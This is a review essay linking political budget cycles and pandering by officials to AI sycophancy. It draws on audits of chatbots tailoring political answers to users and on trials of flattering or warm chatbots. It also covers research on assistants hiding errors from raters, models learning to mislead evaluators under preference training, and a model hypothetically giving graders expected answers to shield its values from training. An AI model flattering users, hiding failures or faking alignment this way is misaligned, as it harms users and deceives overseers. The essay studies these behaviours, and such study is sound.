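Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most people do. They also scored the user's and the chatbot's vocabulary in 7,674 real political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, from −1 for wholly liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker," to +1 for wholly conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant." When a user's score was one point higher, the chatbot's was 0.32 points higher on average. This shows that chatbots adapt to real people as well as simulated ones, but repeating someone's words is a mild form of agreement that people use to be polite.

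In a larger audit of newer models, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In most conversations, a scripted user revealed a view over seven messages, asked a direct question such as whether abortion should be legal, then pressed twice for an answer. Two AI judges rated each position on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They counted an answer as a refusal if it described both sides without taking a position.

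| System | Refusals on abortion | How answers varied with the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Took a position with strong conservatives 35% of the time and with other users 3% of the time |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | Averaged 4.1 for strong liberals and 0.1 for strong conservatives |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Averaged between 6.7 and 8.4, depending on the user |
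| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Averaged 0.1 for strong conservatives and as much as 8.2 for others |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | Never took a position |

If refusals counted as neutral answers, every system except GPT-5.5 would look balanced. Counting them separately shows that some systems also vary in whom they answer. Users can't notice this because each sees only their own conversation. But the averages for systems that usually refuse are based on few answers, only 65 in Claude's case.

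As a control, Timoneda asked about pineapple on pizza. All six systems shifted toward the user's opinion, which is harmless and may even make them more pleasant to talk to. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position with every user, while Grok conceded the most to climate skeptics.

Both audits therefore found the least accommodation where the evidence or moral consensus is strongest. One explanation is that the models are rarely uncertain about such questions, so training has little agreement with users to amplify. Another is that developers work harder to prevent answers that would embarrass them. Timoneda argues that systems hold back on politics because of policy rather than inability, since every system adapts its answers about pizza to users. The pizza result does rule out inability, but it can't show whether the restraint comes from developers' rules or the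 models' confidence, because knowledge can't settle a question of taste.

The models also had the information needed to pander. When the scripted user asked to be placed on a political scale, the models' average placements put the assigned views in the right order on all three topics with a full range of opinions. Politicians pay for polls to get similar information, but polls describe voters only as a group.

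Accommodation can change from one version to the next. Grok 3 adapted to both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the audit, so its results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may not describe the models people use now.

Users who know that an AI accommodates them can't fully correct for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models a well-informed AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it biases its advice toward what the user would like to believe. Users who expect this can discount the predictable part of the bias, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts.

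For example, suppose a policy has a 50% chance of working. An AI has a 90% chance of telling the policy's supporters that it will work if that is true, and a 70% chance if it is false. A supporter who knows these figures and is told the policy will work should raise their estimate only from 50% to 56%. One who takes the AI at its word will be far too confident.

### Does the model know better?

Much of this evidence is about models agreeing with users, which a model can also do because it doesn't know the right answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 factual questions right when the wording is neutral, but only 55 right when the user suggests a wrong answer. At least 25 of its 45 mistakes come from the suggestion. More knowledge would fix the 20 mistakes it makes with neutral wording.

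Tests that put the same question both ways can separate pandering from an inability to answer correctly. Shapira and colleagues used such pairs, but their main measurement, the reward gap, shows which answers the reward model scores higher, not whether the language model can produce the correct one. The election question in Bisbee and colleagues' study is similar to a paired test. ChatGPT gave most users a flat no, so it could have given far-right users the same answer instead of a softer one.

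Timoneda's abortion results show inconsistency, but they can't show pandering in this sense, because there is no fact that the model could have learned and then withheld. A system that presents one view as its own to one person and a different view to the next misleads at least one of them about what it would say to others.

A model dropping a right answer under pushback is better evidence of pandering, but still imperfect. The answer may have been a lucky guess, and it is reasonable to doubt a guess when someone objects. The objections in Yang and colleagues' test also escalate from simple disagreement to a citation, and a model that gives way to a citation may have been persuaded by it. But if a model gives the right answer every time the question is neutral, then abandons it because someone says "I don't think that's right," the objection has added no information about the question.

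Even that doesn't prove that the model knows better when it answers. OpenAI called GPT‑4o's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous," but a reply is insincere only if the model believes something different from what it says, and OpenAI gave no evidence of such a belief in either of its accounts. The distinction may not matter much to people who rely on the answer, but it affects the remedy, because teaching a model more facts won't help if it already knows the right answer and gives a different one.

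Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model in training wrote that it believed one answer was right but would give the answer its graders expected, so that training wouldn't weaken its honesty, that would be much stronger evidence of pandering than a wrong answer alone.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, an official who shares the public's interests can still pander in order to stay in office and do the right thing later. An AI system could pander for the same kind of reason, since training can change its values and giving the expected answer might protect them.

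## What happens when the benefits come before the vote and the costs after it?

Someone using an AI can check its answer about whether muscle turns into fat before rating it, but not its advice about whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, because the consequences haven't happened yet. Voters have the same problem during a political budget cycle, when a government might raise pensions before an election and taxes after it.

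Suppose an official can choose one of two actions.

| Action | Effect before the vote | Effect after the vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | −5 | −2 |
| Y | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Y is better for people by four points. But voters judge before the later effects arrive, so they may not take them into account. If later effects count with probability q, voters give X an average score of 3 − 5q and Y an average score of 1 + q. X wins more approval if

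3 − 5q > 1 + q,

which is true whenever q is below one third. At q = 0.2, for example, X scores 2 and Y scores 1.2.

The threshold for q is X's advantage now (2) divided by its disadvantage later (6), or one third. A larger later harm lowers the threshold, so large later harms are easier to prevent than small ones. If X took 2 points from people later instead of 5, it would still be worse than Y overall, but it would win approval unless q was above two thirds.

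These figures assume that stronger feelings produce more approval, which isn't true of a simple majority vote. In such a vote, X wins if fewer than half of voters foresee the later effects and the rest see only the early ones.

### Voters with short memories

The economist William Nordhaus's 1975 model of this problem set off the research that Brender and Drazen (2006) review in *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?* In the model, voters judge a government by its record and remember recent events best, so governments stimulate the economy before an election. Unemployment falls quickly and inflation rises later, so voters benefit before they vote and feel the harm afterward.

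Voters do live through the costs eventually, but by the next election they may have forgotten much of them. Suppose elections are four years apart, and the later effects of X and Y arrive in the year after each one. By the next election, those effects are three years old. If memories lose half their force each year, the effects count for only an eighth of their original weight. A government that chooses X every term then scores 3 − 5/8, or about 2.4, at each election, while one that chooses Y scores about 1.1. For Y to win, memories would have to keep about 70% of their force from one year to the next.

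The model's weak point is its assumption that voters never catch on to a trick that governments repeat every few years. In 1989 Nordhaus argued that people who can't tell the effects of policy from luck might reasonably judge a government by simple measures such as unemployment and inflation. That is a fair defense of judging by results, but it doesn't explain why people would give so little weight to the bad results that follow every election.

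### Voters who know what officials are doing

Kenneth Rogoff and Anne Sibert (1988) and Rogoff (1990) showed that a budget cycle doesn't require forgetful voters. *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies* (De Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu, 2023) describes the voters in Rogoff's model as rational people who understand politicians' incentives but can't fully observe what politicians do with the budget. These voters want a competent official. Because a competent official can provide more from the same taxes, generous spending before an election is a sign of competence.

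For example, suppose a mayor can spend money on roads, which everyone sees, or on water pipes, which nobody thinks about until they burst. A competent mayor can repair 12 roads without neglecting the pipes, and a less competent one can repair 10. Either can repair more by neglecting the pipes, but the harm, in points, is the square of the number of extra roads. Both mayors care about this harm, but they also value another term at 8 points.

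| Roads repaired | Harm if the mayor is competent | Harm if the mayor is less competent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 4 |
| 13 | 1 | 9 |

If competent mayors repaired 12 roads, less competent mayors would copy them, because the harm of 4 is less than the 8 that a term is worth to them. Competent mayors therefore repair 13. Copying that would mean a harm of 9, which is more than a term is worth, so less competent mayors repair 10 roads and lose the election.

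Voters in this city know that a mayor who repairs 13 roads has neglected the pipes, and they are right to reelect that mayor anyway. The neglect continues because a competent mayor who repaired 12 roads and looked after the pipes would look like a less competent one posing as competent. Here the more competent official does the damage, whereas in the pandering model with competent and less competent officials, the less competent ones went against their own information. Voters do benefit from the damage, because they learn which mayors to keep.

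According to Afonso, Alves and Leal (2026), in *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, Rogoff's theory also implies that before an election governments will favor current spending over long-term investment, whose benefits voters notice less quickly.

Min Shi and Jakob Svensson changed two assumptions in a model they published in 2006. Their officials set the budget before they know how competent they are, and some voters can't see how much the government borrows. Suppose every government collects 100 in taxes, and the value of the services it provides is

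services = 100 + competence + borrowing,

where competence can be anything from −5 to 5. Voters who can't see the borrowing expect it to be 4. If they get services worth 107, they subtract 104 and correctly conclude that the official's competence is 3. If the same official had refused to borrow, they would have gotten services worth 103 and concluded that it was −1.

So every official borrows 4, and voters think exactly as well of each official as they would if nobody had borrowed. But an official who stopped borrowing alone would look worse to voters. People who write job references have the same problem once employers expect exaggeration. An AI might too if people expect it to flatter them, since a plain compliment could then sound like criticism.

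Officials borrow less when more voters can see them doing it. Suppose an official who borrows an amount b suffers a penalty of b²/2, but each unit borrowed improves the official's prospects by 4u, where u is the share of voters who can't see the borrowing. The official does best by borrowing 4u, which is 4 if no voters can see the debt and 2 if half can. If the office were more valuable, the official would borrow more. Shi and Svensson expected larger cycles in developing countries because, as de Haan and colleagues report their argument, politicians there gain more from staying in power and fewer voters are well informed.

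In both of these later models, warning voters that politicians manipulate budgets before elections would achieve nothing, because the voters already know this. They would need to see the pipes or the debt itself.

### Spending to show whose side an official is on

Officials may also want to appear caring as well as competent. *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics* (Maskin and Tirole, 2014) studies officials who care more about some groups than others, when voters don't know which. These officials use "pork," which is spending that benefits one group at everybody's expense, to try to tell each group, in the paper's words, "I care about you."

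Suppose the electorate consists of 100 groups of equal size, and the official favors 30 of them. A project is worth 3 to the group that gets it and costs the whole electorate 4, so every project costs more than it is worth. The official would fund 30 projects without an election to face, but funds 51 to get reelected, including 21 for groups the official doesn't care about.

A group that receives a project knows that it may be one of the 21 that the official doesn't really favor. But 30 of the 51 funded groups are real favorites, so there is a 59% chance that the official will fund the group again after the election. There is only a 30% chance that a challenger who also favors 30 groups, but not necessarily the same ones, would fund it. So the group is right to vote for the incumbent, and so are the other 50. Together the 100 groups lose 51 points instead of 30.

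Even if voters forget nothing, Maskin and Tirole expect officials to deliver more pork just before an election and hide more of its cost, because that is when keeping the job matters most to them compared with everything else.

Showing voters the total bill changes nothing if they already know how much an official likes to spend. If they don't, a large total may convince them that they have elected a big spender. Suppose half of all officials favor 40 groups and half favor only 10. When each group sees only its own project, both kinds of official can win by funding a bare majority of the groups. When everyone can see the total, the outcome depends on how wasteful the projects are.

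| Value of a project to its group, per dollar of cost | Officials who favor 40 groups | Officials who favor 10 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Below 27 cents | Fund 40 and lose | Fund fewer than 10 and win |
| 27 to 60 cents | Fund a bare majority and win | Fund 10 or fewer and win |
| Above 60 cents | Fund a bare majority and win | Fund a bare majority and win |

(This assumes that officials want another term enough to change how many projects they fund, but not enough to give up all of them.)

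In the top row, when voters can see total spending, the winning officials spend less than they would without an election. But the projects in the earlier example return 75 cents on the dollar, which puts them in the bottom row, where seeing the total makes no difference. Visibility prevents the most wasteful spending but not moderately wasteful spending, much as a large later harm was easier to prevent than a small one in the case of X and Y.

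### How large are the cycles?

Shi and Svensson tested their theory on 85 countries and found that government deficits rose by almost 1% of GDP in election years. De Haan and colleagues studied 104 emerging and developing economies and found that the primary deficit, which excludes interest on existing debt, rose by 0.6% of GDP around elections. That increase is as large as these countries' average primary deficit over the period studied.

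| Research | Countries | Years | Change around elections, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Svensson | 85 developed and developing | 1975–1995 | Deficit up almost 1 point |
| de Haan and colleagues | 104 emerging and developing | 1993–2022 | Primary deficit up 0.6 points |
| Afonso and colleagues | 27 members of the European Union | 2000–2024 | Primary spending up about 0.5 points |

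In the developing economies, governments spent more, especially on public employees' pay, and collected less in indirect taxes such as sales taxes. Nearly all of this happened in the 12 months before the vote. In the 12 months after it, governments reversed at least part of the spending increase, but they did much of this by cutting public investment, whose benefits take longest to arrive. Neither tax revenue nor the primary balance (the budget balance excluding interest payments) recovered.

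De Haan and colleagues conclude that deficits ratchet upward from one election to the next, which goes a little beyond their evidence. They found no statistically significant reversal in the year after an election, but that doesn't show that the deficit stays higher for good. Even a slow recovery, though, would be costly in a country that votes every four or five years.

The European results are the best evidence that governments plan these increases. Afonso and colleagues used quarterly data, which show when spending began to rise. Public investment began to accelerate at least a year and a half before an election, while public employees' pay was the only item that clearly accelerated in the quarter of the vote. The early rise in investment fits poorly with Rogoff's prediction, though a bridge that opens just before an election is as visible as a pay rise.

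Afonso and colleagues found that spending rose before scheduled elections, but not before early ones, whether the government had fallen or called a snap election. This is what we would expect if governments need time to put the money in the budget. If governments spent more whenever politics was tense, spending would have risen before early elections too.

The increase also seems to depend on whether one party or a coalition governs, and on how much debt the country already has. Afonso and colleagues' estimates imply a rise of about 0.9% of GDP under single-party governments and 0.4% under coalitions, possibly because coalition partners watch one another. The rise is about 0.1% in countries whose debt averages more than 90% of GDP and 0.6% in the rest. Both differences are statistically weak, but the second fits the idea that governments hold back when voters are already worried about debt.

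There is good reason to be suspicious of this whole literature, however. Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, analyzed 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to get reelected. They found much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results that show such manipulation. If 100 teams look for a cycle that doesn't exist, about five of them will get a statistically significant result by chance. If only those five publish, readers will get the wrong impression. Mandon and Cazals also found that this bias had shrunk over the previous 25 years of research but hadn't gone away.

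De Haan and colleagues read the same analysis more favorably, as evidence of a cycle that is statistically significant but economically small. An earlier review of 1,198 estimates from 88 studies supports that reading. It found publication bias, but a small cycle remained after correcting for it. After accounting for other influences, the average correlation with elections was about 0.05 for spending and −0.11 for the budget balance. Squaring these shows that elections account for a quarter of 1% of the remaining variation in spending and about 1% of that in the balance.

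A small average effect can hide large differences between countries. A study that let the effect vary among 65 democracies found that elections significantly affected the budget balance in 23 of them, by between 0.13% of GDP in Italy and 2.56% in Turkey. Economists disagree about why these countries differ from the rest. Brender and Drazen argued in 2005 that the cycle occurs in new democracies, during their first four elections, and disappears from large samples when those countries are excluded. But de Haan and colleagues found no difference between the first four elections and later ones in the developing world, and most European Union members are past their first four elections, so voters' inexperience is at most part of the explanation.

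### Does it win votes?

In all of these models, officials spend because they expect it to help them stay in office. Brender and Drazen point out that economists had looked for budget cycles for decades without testing across countries whether spending helps leaders get reelected. They tested this on about 350 election campaigns in 74 democracies from 1960 to 2003, comparing how the budget balance changed in the election year with whether the leader won another term.

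Brender and Drazen found no group of countries in which deficits helped leaders win reelection, whether the countries were rich or poor, new or old democracies, or presidential or parliamentary systems. In developed countries and old democracies, a leader's chance of reelection fell by seven to nine percentage points when the budget balance worsened by 1% of GDP in an election year. In new democracies, where they had earlier found the clearest election-year budget cycles, deficits made no significant difference.

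Their results for economic growth are a more direct problem for Nordhaus. In poorer countries and new democracies, one extra percentage point of annual growth over a leader's whole term raised the chance of reelection by seven to nine percentage points. But growth in the election year had no additional effect, although voters with short memories should have cared about that year most. Voters in poorer countries also rewarded leaders only for growth that came from within the country, not for growth that came from the world economy, which suggests that they can sometimes tell policy from luck.

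The finding that deficits hurt leaders' chances of reelection is less certain, because leaders who are about to lose have the most reason to borrow. Suppose 50 leaders are safe, with an 80% chance of winning, and 50 are in trouble, with a 30% chance. If only the ones in trouble borrow, and this raises their chance to 40%, borrowers will win half as often as everyone else, even though borrowing helped them all. Brender and Drazen tried to rule this out by accounting for each leader's share of the vote in the previous election or the size of their party in parliament, and the results held. But a leader can lose a lot of support in four years, so this doesn't fully solve the problem.

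Other researchers have found that budget cycles do win votes, though not many. They measured the vote share of every party in a governing coalition, across 59 democracies, rather than whether the leader stayed in office. A deficit cycle was associated with a gain of about 1.1 percentage points in a governing party's vote share, and a spending cycle with a gain of about 2.5 points. When they kept only countries with a long record of democracy, the gain from deficits was no longer significant, but spending still helped. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, since a coalition can gain votes in an election that removes its leader from office. It makes sense for voters to reward spending more readily than borrowing if they can see the services but not the debt.

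Even on the more favorable estimates, then, governments get little for their money. There are several possible reasons why they keep spending it.

Shi and Svensson's model predicts that borrowing wins officials no votes on average. Voters expect the borrowing and discount for it, and an official who stopped would be worse off. The lack of any reward in new democracies fits this model. Rogoff's model fits less well, because in it the competent officials are the ones who overspend and win, so spending and reelection should go together. Neither model explains why voters in old democracies would punish deficits. To do so, voters must be able to see the deficits and must dislike them.

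Leaders may also spend before elections for reasons other than keeping their jobs. Brender and Drazen suggest that elections are a dangerous time for a new democracy and that its leaders spend money to keep the public loyal to the system itself, but they didn't test this. The explanation looks incomplete, because de Haan and colleagues found that in developing economies, deficits rose around elections about as much in non-democracies as in democracies. An autocrat who is certain to win may still seek approval, because winning by a large margin makes the regime look strong and discourages opponents.

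The total deficit may also be the wrong measure. A government can move money from groups whose votes it can't win to groups whose votes it can, without borrowing. Voters can also dislike deficits in general and still reward spending that comes to them. In the example with 100 groups, the 51 that got projects voted for the official because of their own project, whatever they thought of the total.

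Or officials may just be wrong about what voters want. There is some direct evidence of this from research on natural disasters.

### Relief and preparedness

A government can spend money preparing for a flood or wait and spend it helping the victims. Preparedness has the opposite timing to action X, because its costs come first and its benefits come later, if at all. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used American data on disasters, government spending and election returns, and found that voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. Yet they estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage.

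Short-sightedness, the explanation in the paper's title, is less plausible here than it first seems. By the same arithmetic as for X and Y, spending $1 now to save $15 later should win approval if the probability that the later savings count is more than 1/15, or about 7%. Even the forgetful voters in the example from Nordhaus's model, who gave later effects an eighth of their weight, would support it. To be indifferent to preparedness, voters would have to ignore nearly all of the future, be unaware of the spending, or doubt the savings.

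Surveys suggest that most people care about preparing for disasters. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median person gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half and try to explain why people don't support more, but it is a far larger share than the government gives. They estimate that federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, which would put preparedness at about 3% of the total.

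In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) draw the opposite conclusion from the same 48% and add new evidence. In large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programs. They preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention. Many brought up prevention before the survey mentioned it.

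People may be more farsighted in a survey than in a voting booth. To check this, Gilens and colleagues collected all the ballot measures on disaster prevention from a national database and found that they were as likely to pass as measures on other subjects. This is good evidence that people will vote for prevention when asked about it directly.

Both findings may be true because voters aren't asked directly in an ordinary election. They hear about relief because it follows an event that has been on the news for days, but a flood wall that works produces no news. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would be willing to reward preparedness but seldom learn that it has happened. In terms of X and Y, q is low because people lack the information, not because they don't care.

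Officials may make this worse by misreading the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief. Legislators responded to what they thought voters wanted, but they were still more willing to spend on relief. Gilens and colleagues found that the legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. Officials who think voters don't care about preparedness have no reason to publicize it. Voters then don't hear about it and don't reward it, which seems to confirm what the officials believed.

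Short-sightedness still plays some part. Bechtel and Mannino found that more patient people gave more to preparedness and were more likely to support building a local dam to reduce flood damage. People who had lived through a disaster didn't favor preparedness more than others did, so experiencing the later costs doesn't seem to make voters more willing to prevent them. Information had a modest effect. People who were told that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more of the $100 million to preparedness, though they had no way to check the claim.

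Even well-informed, patient voters could get too little preparedness. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models fully rational voters who are certain that officials spend less on prevention than is good for voters, but still reelect those officials at very high rates. This result depends on voters being unable to observe politicians' motives.

Suppose 20 of every 100 officials are crooked and would pass flood-defense money to their friends. Nobody can tell until a flood comes, which makes flood defenses attractive to crooks. If voters think a crooked official is five times as likely as an honest one to propose such a project, they will conclude that 56% of those who propose one are crooked, and will vote out anyone who does. Every official who wants to stay in office then leaves flood defenses alone. Voters know they are badly protected, but they have no reason to blame the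 incumbent, who has done what any other official would do.

If distrust were the main cause, people who distrust the government should support preparedness less. Gilens and colleagues found majority support even among them, and Bechtel and Mannino found no clear link between political trust and either of their measures. But both surveys measured opinions of a policy, while the crooked officials in the example make voters suspicious of the person proposing it. Someone can want a flood wall very much without trusting the mayor who offers to build it.

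## Do AI systems win approval now at the cost of harm later?

Suppose someone falls out with a friend and asks an AI who was in the wrong. An answer that takes their side feels good immediately. If it also leads them to lose the friendship, they will find out long after they have rated the answer. Political budget cycles have the same timing, with governments spending more before an election and voters bearing the consequences afterward.

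To show that people approve of AI behavior that later harms them, an experiment has to measure both the approval and the harm. Most of the evidence is good on only one of these. Some experiments measure real people's approval but stop before much harm could appear, and others find serious harm but only to simulated users.

### Taking the user's side

The best-known evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the poster's behavior 51% of the time.

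The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, two of which had already appeared in a 2025 preprint. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a critical AI in an eight-round live chat. The flattering AI made people more certain they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

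| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right, compared with the critical AI | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People still preferred the flattering answers, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher. After the live chat, they also rated their likelihood of coming back 13% higher. Labeling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but didn't make it less persuasive.

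The effect is smallest in the most realistic experiment, where the 10% difference is about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect also comes from comparing a flattering AI with a critical one. Criticism may make people more willing to apologize, so part of the difference could come from the critical AI doing good rather than the flattering AI doing harm. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral AI because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

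Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare a flattering AI with a neutral one. In their study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism accounts for some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found. But if people hear approval in neutral replies, comparing flattery with those replies will understate its effect.

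Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions, not what happened to their friendships. Some people in the live chat may have had nothing to apologize for in their conflict. The intentions probably affect what people do to some extent, since people seem to act on what an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

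### After several weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Three groups discussed a personal matter every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, and a fourth group had no AI. People with the flattering AI felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. The effects on the rest of their lives were mostly too small to detect.

| Outcome | Flattering AI compared with neutral AI, in standard deviations |
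|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference (0.08 lower) |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference (0.03 lower) |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference (0.01 higher) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference (0.06 higher) |

The lower satisfaction is the best experimental evidence so far that an AI people like can leave them worse off over time. The effect is small, 5.51 in the flattering group compared with 5.70 in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random person from the flattering group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the AI made no difference. The team had listed this outcome as exploratory, so another trial should confirm it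 before anyone relies on it.

A plausible explanation for the loss of satisfaction is that friends may seem less rewarding when an AI is almost as understanding and takes no effort. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. In the flattering group, this gap was only 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the loss. Thumbs-up ratings after each conversation would not capture this loss, because people enjoyed the conversations and the loss occurred outside them.

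Even so, when Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering AI. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied warmth instead of agreement. They adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

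In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. But people's attachment to the AI grew over the four weeks. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, especially if they used a warm version. Psychologists describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

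Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health, though that doesn't amount to harm. People also didn't find the warm versions more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings overestimate how much people will approve of a relationship-seeking AI in the long run, and their data support this. But the warm versions were still ahead at the end, so ratings from the last week would have favored them too. People liked the moderately warm versions best, so more warmth didn't always bring more approval.

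The evidence on heavy use is harder to interpret. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more at the end of the month, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores on the same measures. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may become lonelier and turn to a chatbot more, even if the chatbot does no harm.

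Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot. People spent the most time with an emotionally engaging voice, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. At equal usage, they were also less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, so the version people used most wasn't the most harmful. The comparison at equal usage is less reliable than it sounds, because the voice itself made people talk longer. Overall, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. The trial didn't measure learning, so it can't show whether relying on a chatbot leaves people less able to work things out for themselves.

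None of these trials could rule out rare but serious harm. Cheng and colleagues mention cases that link sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would have only an 18% chance of including at least one such person. At that rate, the chatbot would seriously harm 10,000 out of 100 million users.

### Answers that only look right

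An AI can also win approval by hiding its mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of what an AI did.

Suppose an AI assistant tries to install a program, and the user sees only a log. The attempt has a 50% chance of success. Success gains 6 points and failure loses 4. If the attempt fails, the assistant can hide the error message and leave the log empty, but failure then loses 5 points because the user has less information to fix the problem with. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, which would score 0. The user therefore estimates an average loss of only 1 point.

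| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the user who rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Training on this user's ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. The training would stop teaching this only if the user thought there was more than an 80% chance that an empty log meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors this way deceptive inflation, or gaining approval by making people overestimate the results.

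They call the opposite problem overjustification. Suppose an installation always succeeds, but the log is empty unless something goes wrong. The user thinks an empty log has only a 30% chance of meaning success, so a success worth 6 points appears to be worth 1.8. The assistant can prove that it did the work by printing a long log, but reading it takes up time and attention that the user values at 2 points. The user then sees the result's full value, but that value has dropped from 6 to 4. The competent mayor who neglected the water pipes to repair a thirteenth road had the same problem, because doing the job well wasn't enough to get credit for it.

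Lang and colleagues prove that if training on these ratings leads to a worse AI than the best possible one, at least one of the two problems must be present. The reason is that

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The AI that training selects looks better to raters than the best one but is worse. Raters must therefore either overestimate it more than the best one (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification). The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It shows what ratings reward, but not how often real training goes wrong.

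Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators to test for the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages or write programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. Preference training made the models' work more convincing but barely more correct.

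| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on general preferences | 9.4 points | From 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, reward based on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | From 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | From 29.6% to 47.9% |

The reading models learned to invent more believable evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the few tests evaluators had time to write.

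Later work casts serious doubt on what caused this. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the original code cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model didn't receive the passages at all. When the researchers fixed these faults for one of the two reading setups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's scores no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

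The people in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers, but the new work greatly weakens the claim that ordinary preference training was responsible. If a model can't find the right answer and the judge can't recognize it, the model can score better only by sounding right. Once both had the passage, giving correct answers was an effective way to score well. Chandna and colleagues found that the code had also cut about a third of the programming problems short, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation.

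*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other tasks. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of the model's answers after preference training, a 48% increase. In a test about products for sale, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. These results show that the answers got worse, but they don't show that anyone was harmed. *RLHS* (2025) comes closer to showing harm. People's satisfaction with a model trained on immediate ratings fell sharply once they saw how their choices had turned out, though the choices were in shopping scenarios.

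### Singling out the users who can be fooled

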